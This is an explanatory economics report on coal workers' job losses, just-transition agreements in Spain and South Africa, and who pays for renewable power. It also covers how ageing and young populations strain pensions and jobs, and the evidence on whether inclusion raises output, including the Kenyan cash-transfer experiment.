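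Coal had paid people without a degree unusually well. Only 7 per cent of the coal workers had one, compared with 38 per cent of the comparison group, yet the coal workers earned about $15,000 more a year. Some of that extra pay probably compensated them for danger and dust, so a former miner who now drives a delivery van has lost less in well-being than in pay. But the comparison group included some people who had worked in coal for part of the five years, and their losses make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

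Studies in other countries find losses of very different sizes:

| Country | Workers studied | Comparison group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,500 long-term coal workers, with or without a layoff | Similar full-time workers | 1.6 years' pay over 8 years |
| United Kingdom | Over 2,000 miners who lost their jobs | Similar manual workers in manufacturing | 4 to 6 years' pay over the long run |
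| Turkey | Coal workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs | Similar workers who kept their jobs | About 1 year's pay over 5 years |

The British figures come from *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud and colleagues, 2024), a study of the collapse of the UK coal industry. A year after losing their jobs, miners earned 80 to 90 per cent less than before, largely because many had no work. Fifteen years later, their earnings were still well below their earlier level. The loss is larger than the American one partly because the study follows miners for longer and counts only those who lost their jobs. Many British miners also had to look for work during the mass unemployment of the 1980s.

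Turkey is still building coal power stations, so a miner whose pit closes there can often find another coal job. In *The Cost of Job Loss for Coal Miners in Turkey*, Ayhan and Lehmann (2026) report that miners who did so had little or no lasting loss in daily wages. Those who moved to other industries earned about 18 per cent less a day, and underground miners who left coal earned 26 to 30 per cent less. If the whole industry closed, there would be no other coal jobs to move to, so the average loss of one year's pay probably underestimates what miners would lose in a phase-out.

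Power station workers can also lose much of their income. In Australia, the e61 Institute, a research organisation, used tax records to follow workers whose coal-fired stations closed between 2010 and 2020. Their earnings fell by almost 70 per cent in the first year and were still 51 per cent lower after four years, according to the Newcastle Herald's *Workers pay high price for power plant closures*.

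These studies are good evidence of how much workers lose when coal jobs disappear, whatever the cause, but poor evidence of how many jobs renewable energy destroys. Colmer and colleagues cite an estimate that cheap natural gas caused 92 per cent of the fall in American coal production between 2008 and 2016, and environmental rules another 6 per cent. British coal declined long before solar power was competitive.

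### From the mine to the school budget

Coal jobs are far more geographically concentrated than most other jobs. In the 5 per cent of American coal counties that depended most on coal jobs, at least 227 of every 1,000 workers worked in coal in 2011. The corresponding figure for construction was 94. A builder who loses her job in Chicago has hundreds of other employers within driving distance, but in parts of West Virginia the other employers depend on miners' spending.

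Suppose a mine pays $45 million a year in wages to people in one valley. Of every dollar people there earn, 20 cents becomes income for a neighbour who works somewhere like the garage or the café. The first round of spending adds $9 million, the next adds $1.8 million, and later rounds bring the valley's total income to about $56 million a year. When the mine closes, the valley loses all of it, including about $11 million that went to people who did not work for the mine.

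Local government also loses money when a mine closes, because the mine pays property tax and, in many American states, a tax on each ton of coal. Boone County in West Virginia closed three elementary schools in 2016 after its coal revenue collapsed. A school that loses a fifth of its pupils still has to heat the same building and run the same bus, so its cost per pupil rises as its revenue falls. The strain on schools gives parents who can afford to move another reason to leave.

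Owning a home can make it hard for coal workers to move for a new job. About 91 per cent of the long-term American coal workers owned their homes, and house prices tend to fall when a town's main employer closes. A miner who could find work 300 miles away may have to sell his house for half of what he paid, or be unable to sell it at all.

Coal plant closures also affect people in other jobs. Pham, Jolley and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of Coal-fired Power Plants’ Closures on Local Employment*, found that when American coal generators closed, younger men who had lost power sector jobs tended to crowd women out of other industries, while older men had more trouble finding work and left the labour force. Annual income fell for both sexes, but more for men. A support scheme limited to former power station employees would therefore miss the women they displaced.

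### Who pays for cleaner power at home

Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, but they and the power lines that connect them cost a lot to build. Electricity companies usually recover the cost of the grid through customers' bills, and how they set those bills determines which households pay.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 homes share grid costs of $300,000 a year. Each buys 3,000 kilowatt-hours, so a charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour covers the cost and every home pays $300. The 200 richest households then install solar panels and cut their purchases to 1,000 kilowatt-hours each. They still use the grid at night, so the grid costs as much as before. The company now has to charge 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so homes without panels pay $346 and homes with panels pay $115.

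A fixed monthly charge would stop solar owners from shifting grid costs onto other customers, but households that use little electricity would then pay as much for the grid as those that use a lot. Solar panels can also save everyone money if they reduce demand at the busiest hours, because the power company then needs fewer power stations. The cost shift is most worrying where solar spreads fast and the grid has large fixed debts. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, and homes and factories that can't afford them now cover more of the cost of the government's long-term contracts with power stations.

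Subsidies for renewable power can also burden poor households more than rich ones when they are funded by a levy on electricity bills. A poor household might spend 5 per cent of its income on electricity and a rich one 1 per cent. A levy that adds a tenth to both bills costs the poor household 0.5 per cent of its income and the rich one 0.1 per cent. Germany used such a levy for two decades, then moved the cost to the government budget in 2022, where taxpayers with higher incomes carry more of it. Bills also affect political support for the transition. In *Energy Transition only Works if Development Works*, Banerjee (2026) warns that badly managed transitions in Asia and the Pacific can cause inflation and a backlash that stalls reform.

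Tenants have little chance to benefit from efficient homes. If insulation costs €10,000 and saves €800 a year, it takes twelve and a half years to pay for itself. A landlord has little reason to buy it when the tenant pays the heating bill, and a tenant who may move out after three years has little reason to buy it either. Low-income owners would keep the savings, but the bank may not lend them the €10,000.

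The clearest gains are in villages without a grid, where many of the roughly 730 million people without electricity live. Households there can use solar power without waiting for a grid connection. In a randomised trial in rural Rwanda, Michael Grimm and colleagues gave families a small solar kit with a lamp, a phone charger and a radio. The families spent less on kerosene, candles and batteries, and had better light for housework and study.

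In a later experiment, the same research group offered Rwandan households solar equipment for sale. Many were willing to spend a substantial part of their budgets on it, but most would not pay enough to cover its cost, even in instalments. More households will buy as panels get cheaper. The poorest may get electric light only with a subsidy of perhaps a few dozen dollars, far less than a new power line would cost.

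### Spain's coal agreement and Komati

A just transition is a move away from fossil fuels that supports the workers and places that depend on them. Spain and South Africa both promised one, with quite different results.

Spain's government, mining unions and coal companies signed an agreement in October 2018, two months before most of the remaining mines closed. It covered a little over 1,000 miners. Those aged 48 or over, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. The others received €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and priority for jobs restoring the old mine sites. The government also promised about €250 million for the mining regions.

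The payments to miners largely worked, because they did not depend on new employers arriving. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the governing Socialists gained almost two percentage points in coal-mining areas at the next election, relative to similar places. New jobs came more slowly, and the European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that EU funds for coal regions in five countries, including Spain, had done little to create them. Early pensions protect miners in their fifties, but they don't help younger people, such as a miner's daughter who would once have found work in the mine's office.

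Komati is a coal-fired power station in Mpumalanga, the province where South Africa mines most of its coal. Eskom, the state power company, shut its last unit at the end of October 2022. Days later the World Bank approved a package of $497 million, mostly loans, to dismantle the station and build 150 megawatts of solar power, 70 megawatts of wind power and a large battery on and around the site. Less than a tenth of the package, $47.5 million, was for workers and the community.

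When Eskom shut South Africa's Komati power station in 2022, it moved its permanent staff to other stations, but contract workers lost their jobs and local businesses lost customers. Two years later, Eskom had built almost none of the promised wind and solar capacity. The Presidential Climate Commission, which advises the South African government, concluded that planning with the community should have started well before the closure. In November 2026, members of parliament visited Komati to examine its decommissioning and the measures to soften the social effects, according to PressPortal's *South Africa electricity committee scrutinizes Komati power station decommissioning progress* (2026).

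The timing and purpose of the support explain more of the difference than the amount, since Komati's package was larger than Spain's fund for all its mining regions. Spain agreed what each miner would get before the pits closed, while Komati closed first and most of its money was for equipment. Spain also had an easier task, because a 2010 EU decision had given its subsidised mines eight years' notice and it already had a pension system that could absorb a thousand early retirements. South Africa had power cuts, and about a third of its workforce was unemployed. *More Countries Are Factoring Fairness Into the Clean Energy Transition* (Berwyn, 2026) reports a UN finding that countries with trusted institutions are better placed to move away from fossil fuels, and Spain's advantages fit that pattern.

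South Africa is now more cautious about closing coal plants and is trying other ways to help Mpumalanga. In July 2026, Eskom signalled further delays to closures (Creamer, 2026, *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update*). The African Development Bank approved a $400 million loan for water and electricity projects run by the province's municipalities, which receive the money only when they meet targets for their services (Bloomberg, 2026, *UK backs $400m AfDB loan for South Africa climate push*). The loan could repair some of the damage caused by a shrinking tax base.

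Mpumalanga is also getting wind power without closing mines. SAnews' *Just Energy Transition gathering pace and creating opportunity* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of the coal company Seriti has opened a 155-megawatt wind farm there, the first phase of a planned 900-megawatt complex. The electricity goes to Seriti's coal mines. The project brings new skills and investment to the area before the old jobs disappear, which did not happen at Komati, but it also makes coal cheaper to mine.

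### The cost of staying with fossil fuels

Miners' losses are a reason to support them, but not necessarily to keep the mines open, because continuing to rely on fossil fuels also hurts people. In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*). Such a crisis raises a Kenyan farmer's bus fares and fertiliser costs. According to Global Issues, Guterres said that higher food, fertiliser and fuel prices had contributed to more than 100 countries cutting their growth forecasts that year.

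Renewable energy has its own supply risk, since China has more than 90 per cent of the jobs in battery manufacturing. But solar panels already on roofs would keep working for another twenty years or so if shipments stopped, whereas a country that burns imported oil runs short within weeks if tankers stop arriving.

Climate damage also falls heavily on the people who have least. UN DESA reports that 887 million poor people are exposed to a climate hazard, a figure from the 2025 *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* by UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. The index uses household surveys from 109 countries to check for ten deprivations. The two in health and two in education have a weight of one-sixth each. The other six cover cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and household goods, and have a weight of one-eighteenth each. A household counts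 as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one-third.

For example, a family with a child out of school, no electricity, a dirt floor and a wood fire for cooking scores exactly one-third and counts as poor. If it gets electricity from a solar kit, its score falls to five-eighteenths and it no longer counts as poor, even though its income is the same and the child is still out of school. Clean energy can therefore quickly reduce this kind of measured poverty, and a government would have to look at all ten items to know how the family was doing.

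To find out who faces climate hazards, the researchers combined the surveys with data on extreme heat, drought, floods and air pollution where people live. Of the 1.1 billion people in poverty, 608 million live with extreme heat, 577 million with polluted air, 465 million with floods and 207 million with drought. These groups overlap. In total, 887 million people face at least one of the hazards, and about 651 million face two or more.

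The figure measures exposure to hazards rather than the harm they cause. In a flood-prone district, one family may live on a hill while another loses its house every few years. The figure also includes air pollution, which is not usually considered a climate hazard, although much of it comes from burning the same fuels that heat the planet. In South Asia, 99 per cent of poor people are exposed to at least one of the four hazards, but so are most of their richer neighbours. The poor there differ in having no savings, insurance or air conditioning, which the exposure count does not measure.

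Compensating coal workers would cost little compared with what governments already spend on fossil fuels. Ayhan and Lehmann cite an estimate that nearly five million miners worldwide could lose their jobs in a move away from coal. If each earned $10,000 a year, replacing three years' pay for five million miners would cost $150 billion, spread over many years. The IEA estimates that governments spent about $620 billion on making fossil fuels cheaper for consumers in 2023 alone. The $150 billion excludes the effects on shops, schools and house prices in mining towns, but the true cost would have to be several times higher before money became a good reason to delay.

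Delaying the energy transition would not reliably protect miners. American coal companies cut tens of thousands of jobs because gas had become cheaper, and no government had set a closing date that would have given workers time to prepare. Governments that expect cheap solar power and batteries to undercut their own mines can negotiate pensions and redundancy pay while the mines still make money and the workers still have bargaining power.

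## How ageing and young populations strain jobs and pensions

Governments have little control over how many people will need work in 2040, because nearly all of them are already alive. UN DESA counts population change among the forces reshaping economies, and it creates opposite problems in ageing and young countries. Japan and Italy have fewer workers for each pensioner every year, while in Nigeria and Pakistan far more young people look for work than employers want to hire.

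According to the United Nations (2024), the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. The number of people aged 15 to 64 is changing very unevenly, as Chrimes, Kose and colleagues (2026) show in *The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank book based on UN projections:

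| Region | Aged 15–64 in 2025 (millions) | Change by 2050 (millions) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 701 | −60 | −9 |
| Developing East Asia and Pacific | 1,470 | −206 | −14 |
| Developing Europe and Central Asia | 310 | −17 | −6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 442 | +22 | +5 |
| South Asia | 1,153 | +166 | +14 |
| Middle East and North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan | 514 | +226 | +44 |
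| Sub-Saharan Africa | 746 | +625 | +84 |

Japan has one of the world's oldest populations and Nigeria one of the youngest. In the UN's 2024 projections, Japan's population falls from about 123 million in 2025 to about 105 million in 2050. Its old-age dependency ratio, the number of people of pension age (65 and over) for every 100 of working age, rises from about 50 to about 70. Nigeria's ratio is about 5, and its working-age population grows from 134 million to 232 million over the same 25 years.

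Population projections for the next ten or fifteen years are reliable, because they mostly involve counting children who have already been born. Projections further ahead depend on how many children people will have, and the UN's forecast of world population in 2100 is now 700 million lower than it was a decade ago.

### What ageing does to a pension scheme

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that contributions from this month's wages pay this month's pensions. For the scheme to balance, the money coming in (contribution rate × average wage × number of workers) must equal the money going out (average pension × number of pensioners). Dividing both sides by total wages gives:

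contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

If the average pension is half the average wage and there are 20 pensioners per 100 workers, the contribution rate is 0.5 × 0.20, or 10 per cent. With 35 pensioners per 100 workers, it is 17.5 per cent, so someone who earns $3,000 a month pays $525 instead of $300 for the same pension.

Governments can change the sum in several ways. The table starts from 100 workers and 35 pensioners:

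| What changes | Pensioners | Workers | Contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 100 | 17.5% |
| Five people work longer instead of drawing a pension | 30 | 105 | 14.3% |
| Ten migrants find jobs | 35 | 110 | 15.9% |
| Real wages rise by 20%, and pensions rise with them | 35 | 100 | 17.5% |
| Real wages rise by 20%, but pensions rise only with prices | 35 | 100 | 14.6% |

Later retirement has the largest effect per person, because it adds a contributor and removes a pensioner, but 12 or 13 of the 35 pensioners would still have to keep working to bring the rate back to 10 per cent. Relying on migration alone would require 75 extra workers for every 100 already there, and those migrants will eventually draw pensions too. If the government only cut pensions, they would have to fall from 50 to 29 per cent of the average wage.

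If pensions keep up with wages, higher productivity does not lower the rate, but it makes the rate easier to bear. A worker on a wage of 100 keeps 90 when the rate is 10 per cent and 82.5 when it is 17.5 per cent. A 9 per cent pay rise brings take-home pay back to about 90, which takes about nine years if wages grow by 1 per cent a year. Since a population usually takes decades to age this much, an economy with even modest wage growth can pay for it without making workers poorer, though they will keep less of that growth than their parents did. If pensions rise only with prices, pensioners' incomes fall behind wages instead.

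The dependency ratio also understates the load on contributors, because not everyone of working age pays in. If there are 35 older people for every 100 of working age but only 70 of those 100 contribute, every 100 contributors support 50 pensioners, and the contribution rate is 25 per cent. With 80 contributors, the rate falls to about 22 per cent. Employing more women, disabled people and long-term unemployed people who already live in the country therefore helps a pension scheme in the same way as migration does.

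Later retirement is hardest on people in physical jobs. An accountant can work until 68, but a bricklayer whose back gives out at 60 may spend eight years on disability benefit, and he will probably die younger as well. Older workers who stay on mostly don't keep young people out of work, although that is a more common worry. Chrimes and colleagues describe this worry as an example of the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs. Older people who earn more also spend more, which creates work for others. But a single employer may have only so many senior posts, so a 35-year-old may still wait longer for one when older colleagues stay on.

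### Old age without a pension

This assumes that people pay into pension systems. The International Labour Organization's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* estimates that 79.6 per cent of people above retirement age worldwide receive a pension, compared with less than a quarter in low-income countries.

Informal workers miss out on contributory pensions because no registered employer contributes for them. Some countries let a street vendor join voluntarily, but she then has to pay both the employer's share and her own from an income that changes every week, for a benefit thirty years away. Many schemes also require a minimum number of years of contributions. If the minimum is 15, a man who spends 12 years in a registered factory and the rest of his working life driving an unlicensed taxi may get no monthly pension.

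Worldwide, only half of women in their prime working years have jobs, compared with three quarters of men, according to *Jobs for the next generation*, a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist (Gill, 2026). Women who do work often have shorter careers and lower pay, and these disadvantages compound when pensions are calculated by multiplying years worked by average pay. If each year of work earns a pension of 1.25 per cent of a person's average pay, a man who works 40 years at the average wage gets half of that wage. A woman who works 25 years at 80 per cent of the average wage gets a quarter of it, or half his pension. Real gaps are usually smaller, because some countries credit years spent on childcare and widows may inherit part of a husband's pension. In the European Union, women's pensions are on average about a quarter lower than men's.

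Pensions can also be very small even where coverage is high. China has brought nearly all its older people into some scheme, but the basic pension for rural residents averages only about 200 yuan (roughly $30) a month, a small fraction of what a retired civil servant receives. Thailand pays most older people 600 to 1,000 baht ($18 to $30) a month. Deaths outnumber births there and about half of workers are informal, so Thailand is ageing like a rich country but lacks a rich country's level of pension contributions.

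Young countries will face the same problem later. The number and share of older people are rising in virtually every country, according to the United Nations' *Ageing*. A 25-year-old who sells phone covers in Lagos today will reach 65 in the 2060s. Unless she finds a registered job or the state pays pensions out of taxes, she will depend on her children.

### When a young population is an advantage

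A large working-age group can raise living standards because more people earn and fewer depend on them. Suppose 55 per cent of a country's people are of working age and 60 per cent of those have jobs, so 33 per cent of the population works. If falling birth rates then raise the working-age share to 65 per cent and the same proportion have jobs, 39 per cent of the population works. Output per person is 18 per cent higher, even though each worker produces no more than before. But if job growth lags and only half of working-age people are employed, 32.5 per cent of the population works, slightly less than at the start.

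East Asia benefited when its working-age population grew by 535 million, or 75 per cent, between 1977 and 2002, while factories in China and elsewhere hired millions of workers. In a shorter World Bank note, also called *The Global Jobs Challenge*, Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) look at five periods of rapid job growth, in Australia, Chile, Colombia, South Korea and Singapore. Employment in these periods grew by 3.4 per cent a year on average, about twice as fast as in other years, and investment grew nearly four times as fast. In Korea, between 1986 and 1997, many more people finished secondary school and university, and research spending rose sharply, with private firms paying for almost three quarters of the increase.

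These cases are encouraging, but the researchers chose them because employment had grown. Other countries may have built roads, schools and stock markets without adding many jobs, and a sample of successes would not include them. Sub-Saharan Africa also starts with more government debt, which was 56 per cent of GDP in the median country in 2024, compared with 19 per cent in East Asia in 1977.

Growth does not create many jobs in poorer countries, either. *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs*, from the Center for Global development, a think tank, cites an estimate from the World Bank book's appendix that an extra percentage point of output growth in developing economies goes with about 0.2 points of employment growth, half as much as in advanced economies. Sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year. If the estimate held exactly, output would have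 to grow by more than 12 per cent a year for employment to keep up. The World Bank's *Africa's Pulse* (2025) forecast growth of 4.4 per cent for 2026 and 2027.

That sum should not be taken literally, because people without savings cannot wait for an employer to hire them. They farm a smaller share of the family plot or sell fruit by the road, and statisticians count them as employed. So employment grows roughly in line with population whether the economy does well or badly, and the shortage of jobs shows up in what people earn. Gill reports that extremely poor people work almost as much as everyone else. But 70 per cent of poor workers are self-employed or in a household business, compared with 24 per cent of other workers.

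When good jobs are scarce, young people from richer and poorer families end up in different statistics. A graduate in Cairo whose parents can support him may hold out for an office job and be counted as NEET (not in employment, education or training). A landless labourer's son takes whatever work he can find and is counted as an informal worker. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 60 million young NEETs in 2025, over 70 per cent more than in 2005, even though most of its young people can't afford to be idle.

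The Center for Global Development objects that the World Bank describes a world short of jobs and then proposes to make each worker more productive, which may mean that firms need fewer workers. The think tank contrasts Korea, which industrialised by drawing more people into work, with India, where output grew fast while the share of people in work declined. The contrast is real but a little dated, because India's official surveys have shown that share rising again since 2018, largely because more rural women report working for themselves or unpaid on a family farm. These women already have work but need work that pays, so higher productivity is closer to what they need than the think tank suggests.

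### How many jobs are missing

On the World Bank's blog, its president, Ajay Banga, compares the 1.2 billion young people who will reach working age in developing countries over the next 10 to 15 years with the roughly 400 million jobs those economies are expected to generate. The Bank's book estimates that, of the 1.2 billion, just over 400 million would have a job in 2035 and about 300 million would not be in employment, education or training (NEET). The remaining 500 million or so would still be studying, as the Center for Global Development points out, and many of them would be only 15 or 16. The 300 million is therefore a better measure of the problem than the 800 million people without work that readers might infer from Banga's figures, though it too is a projection based on recent trends.

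The size of the challenge also depends on what one counts:

| Count for 2025–35 | Developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who reach working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Growth in the working-age population, after subtracting those who leave it | 447 million | 234 million |
| Extra jobs needed to keep the same share of people in work as in 2010–19 | 269 million | 168 million |

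Whether China appears to need more jobs for its young people depends on the measure used. It will have about 169 million people aged 15 to 24 in 2035, but even more people will leave working age by then. Young people can still struggle to find work as the workforce shrinks, because a marketing graduate can't simply take over a retiring machinist's job. In sub-Saharan Africa, few people retire, and the number of jobs needed is very large by every measure.

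According to the World Bank's *State of the Africa Region* (2025), 11 million young people in Africa look for work each year, but the economy creates only 3 million wage jobs. A World Bank press release (2025) gives a similar proportion, with 24 per cent of new workers in sub-Saharan Africa getting a wage-paying job. Both figures probably make the situation look better than it is. The 168 million extra jobs in the table work out to nearly 17 million a year, and 3 million would be less than a fifth of that. Wage jobs can also be informal, like that of a cook paid in cash. Nearly nine in ten workers in the region are informal, so the number of new jobs with a contract and a pension must be lower than 3 million a year.

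Unemployment rates show little of this. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the ILO expected world unemployment to stay at about 4.9 per cent in 2026. *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (UN News, 2026) puts the 2025 rate among people aged 15 to 24 at 12.4 per cent, or 67 million people. In the same year 257 million young people were not in employment, education or training (NEET), so at least 190 million of them were not counted as unemployed. In Nepal, anger over youth unemployment helped bring tens of thousands of protesters onto the streets in 2025, and the prime minister resigned.

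### Ageing, youth and automation

Ageing countries have a reason to welcome automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster installed more industrial robots, and that ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Robots have also helped in Japanese nursing homes, some of which use them to lift or monitor residents. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that homes with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping them.

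There is much less evidence that today's AI relieves the labour shortages that ageing causes. An older population needs more people to wash, lift and feed patients, while AI mainly takes over office work. By reducing paperwork, AI may give a nurse an extra half hour on the ward, but cutting clerical jobs at insurers will not end Japan's shortage of carers. Clerks who lose their jobs could retrain as carers, but usually for lower pay.

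Automation can also ease a labour shortage while weakening the pension scheme, because software pays no contributions. If it replaces 5 of the 100 workers in the earlier example and they find no other job, 95 workers support 35 pensioners and the contribution rate rises from 17.5 to 18.4 per cent. Higher wages for the other 95 would help only if pensions did not rise equally fast. A government could tax the employer's extra profit instead, but would have to change the law to put that money into pensions.

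In young countries, the fear is that machines will do the export work that once raised incomes in poorer countries. There is good evidence of this in manufacturing. Marius Faber found that parts of Mexico lost jobs when American factories installed robots that could do the work Mexico had been exporting. The evidence for services is weaker. Outsourcing firms in the Philippines employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, by their trade association's count, and were still hiring. But that was before AI systems could handle long tasks by themselves, so it is a poor guide to the next five years. Chrimes and colleagues note that the direct effect of new technology has tended to be to reduce employment at first, and that this effect may last longer in developing economies, though countries with younger populations adapt more easily.

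Service exports would never have employed most of this generation. An industry the size of the Philippines' would employ less than 2 per cent of the 98 million people Nigeria will add to its working-age population by 2050. Losing these jobs would hurt graduates and women most, and for women a call centre is often one of the few formal employers nearby. Some of the jobs lost would also be among those most likely to come with a pension.

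Care work is the most obvious way for migration to ease both pressures. Ageing countries need carers, and a Nigerian nurse in Osaka would do work that AI cannot while her contributions helped support Japanese pensioners. But Nigeria would lose a nurse it had paid to train. Even if African migrants replaced all of the 60 million working-age people that advanced economies will lose by 2050, that would absorb less than a tenth of the growth in sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population, and the rest would need work closer to home.

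## Whether inclusion raises economic output

UN DESA claims that inclusion raises economic output and gives two estimates. Countries that put off investing in social protection for another ten years could have about 12 per cent less output than countries that invest early. Bringing young people into work could raise a country's GDP by 9.6 per cent over the next decade. Global Issues reports both estimates and Xinhua reports the first, but neither outlet names the model, the countries or the amount of investment behind them. Without those details, the estimates are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

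### How big the two estimates are

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each gap opened evenly over ten years. Delay would then lower growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year, and youth employment would raise it by about 0.9 points. Forecasters expect the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, according to Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026). For a country that would otherwise grow at that pace from an output of 100, the estimates work out like this:

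| | Growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.1% | 136 |
| With the 12 per cent loss | 1.8% | 119 |
| With the 9.6 per cent gain | 4.0% | 149 |

A loss of 12 per cent is about four times the fall in world output in 2020, and output had recovered from that fall by the end of 2021.

The phrase "over the next decade" could mean that GDP is 9.6 per cent higher in the tenth year, as in the table. It could also mean a much smaller gain, with the extra output of all ten years adding up to 9.6 per cent of one year's GDP. If the gain grew by the same amount each year, the extra output in the first case would add up to about 53 per cent of a year's GDP, more than five times as much.

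How to interpret the 12 per cent figure depends mainly on whether the early investors are real or simulated countries. If they are real, they may have been richer or better governed to begin with. If UN DESA simulated the same country with and without the delay, the figure depends on how strongly the modellers assumed that pensions and benefits raise output. Readers would also need to know whether the delaying country keeps its existing schemes, how the early investor pays for new ones, and in which year the comparison ends.

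A British estimate is easier to judge because it is based on a comparison with the Netherlands. One young person in eight in the UK is not in education, employment or training, against one in twenty in the Netherlands. According to Youth Futures Foundation's *The £86bn opportunity*, matching the Dutch rate would put 567,000 more young people in work or education and could add £86 billion to the economy over the long term. That is about £152,000 per person, which seems plausible for several years of work. But £86 billion is only about 3 per cent of the UK's annual output, so a gain of 9.6 per cent looks unachievable for a country like Britain.

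The figure also looks too high for the world as a whole. The 257 million NEET young people counted in Donor Platform's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026* (2026) equal about 7 per cent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If they all found jobs and produced half as much as the average worker, world output would rise by about 3.5 per cent. A young country could gain far more. If it had 60 people in work and 10 NEET young people for every 100 people of working age, and all ten found jobs and produced a little under 60 per cent as much as the average worker, its output would rise by 9.6 per cent.

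UN DESA's figure is therefore conceivable for a young country that finds work for everyone, or for a model that adds large gains in skills and investment. Even then, GDP would overstate the benefit, because many young women who are not in employment, education or training already look after children or relatives, and GDP doesn't count that work unless it is paid.

The 12 per cent estimate implies a very high return. According to ILO (2025) figures, a basic level of social protection would cost low- and middle-income countries an extra 3.3 per cent of their GDP. A country that spent this every year for ten years would have spent about a third of a year's GDP. If its output were then 12 per cent higher, it would gain more than a third of that total each year. Few public investments return as much, though UN DESA may have a bigger programme in mind.

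Other UN figures on the cost of inaction do not confirm the estimate, because they measure different things. ESCAP's *Social Outlook 2024* estimates that in the worst case, 266 million more people in Asia and the Pacific could fall into poverty by 2040. Reversing that increase would cost between 6 and 9 per cent of GDP, but this figure measures the cost of lifting people out of poverty, not lost output. The 2024 edition of the World Social Report put the output lost to recent crises at more than $50 trillion between 2020 and 2030. That loss comes from pandemics, wars and disasters, and better pensions would have prevented only some of it.

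### Where extra output could come from

According to Global Issues, UN DESA says inclusion raises output by enlarging the workforce, improving skills, encouraging innovation and new firms, matching people to jobs better, and spreading productivity gains more widely.

A larger workforce raises output only if there are jobs for the new workers. In its handbook on NEET policies, Cedefop (2025), the European Union's agency for vocational training, advises governments to put job creation first. It acknowledges that the handbook's own subject, policies that connect young people to jobs, would not in itself spur growth. Bruno Crépon and colleagues showed why in a large French trial of job-search help for young graduates. Those who got the help found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce. If a training scheme helps one young woman get a job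 that another would have taken, the country produces little more than before.

Better skills could raise output a great deal, but slowly. *The Price of Inaction*, a study for UNESCO, estimates that future world GDP would be more than $6.5 trillion a year higher if every child were in school and gained basic skills, a gain equal to between 5 and 6 per cent of current world GDP. But a child who learns to read at seven will not start work for about ten years. If UN DESA's comparison ends after a decade, children's schooling can explain little of the 12 per cent gap, and most of it would have to come from adults.

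The strongest evidence on matching people to jobs comes from the United States. In 1960, 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, but by 2010 only 62 per cent were. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow reasoned that talent for medicine or law had not changed, so many gifted women and Black men in 1960 must have been working in other occupations. They built a model that uses each group's occupations and pay to infer the barriers it faced. Using this model, they attribute between 20 and 40 per cent of the growth in market output per person from 1960 to 2010 to the better use of talent.

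American output per person grew by about 2 per cent a year in that period, so better matching contributed perhaps 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year. This is a very large effect for one cause, and it supports UN DESA's view that exclusion wastes enough ability to matter for the whole economy. It is still smaller than the 0.9 or 1.3 points in the illustration above, and it took a civil rights movement and major changes in women's careers. The result also depends on the model's assumption that every group is born with the same spread of talent, which is reasonable. It depends too on how well the model separates barriers from people's own preferences, which is harder to judge.

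Exclusion also reduces the number of inventors. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Ability explains only part of this, because a large gap remained between richer and poorer children with the same maths scores in primary school. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to invent, often in the same field. The researchers estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the rate of white men from well-off families.

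Four times as many inventors would produce less than four times as much innovation, since some would make the same discoveries and others would file patents of little value. In Malawi or Nepal, where most new technology comes from abroad, the number of people able to use it well matters more than the number of patents.

### What happened when Kenyan villages got cash

The best evidence on whether support for poor people also benefits their neighbours comes from a large experiment in Siaya County in western Kenya, reported in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments by mobile phone. The total equalled about nine months of a recipient household's usual spending.

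The researchers had to measure effects on people who got nothing, so they randomised twice. They divided the area's 653 villages into 68 groups and randomly assigned 33 groups to high intensity and 35 to low. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high-intensity groups and one-third in the low-intensity groups. In each chosen village, every household with a thatched roof received the money. These households made up about a third of the total. In the peak year, the payments equalled about 16 per cent of the chosen villages' annual output.

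Eighteen months after the payments began, annual spending was up by $339 in households that had received cash and by $335 in households that had not, in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. The households that received no cash had not run down their savings or borrowed, and gifts from neighbours explain almost none of their extra spending. Their income had risen by $225, mostly from wages. Recipients did not work noticeably less.

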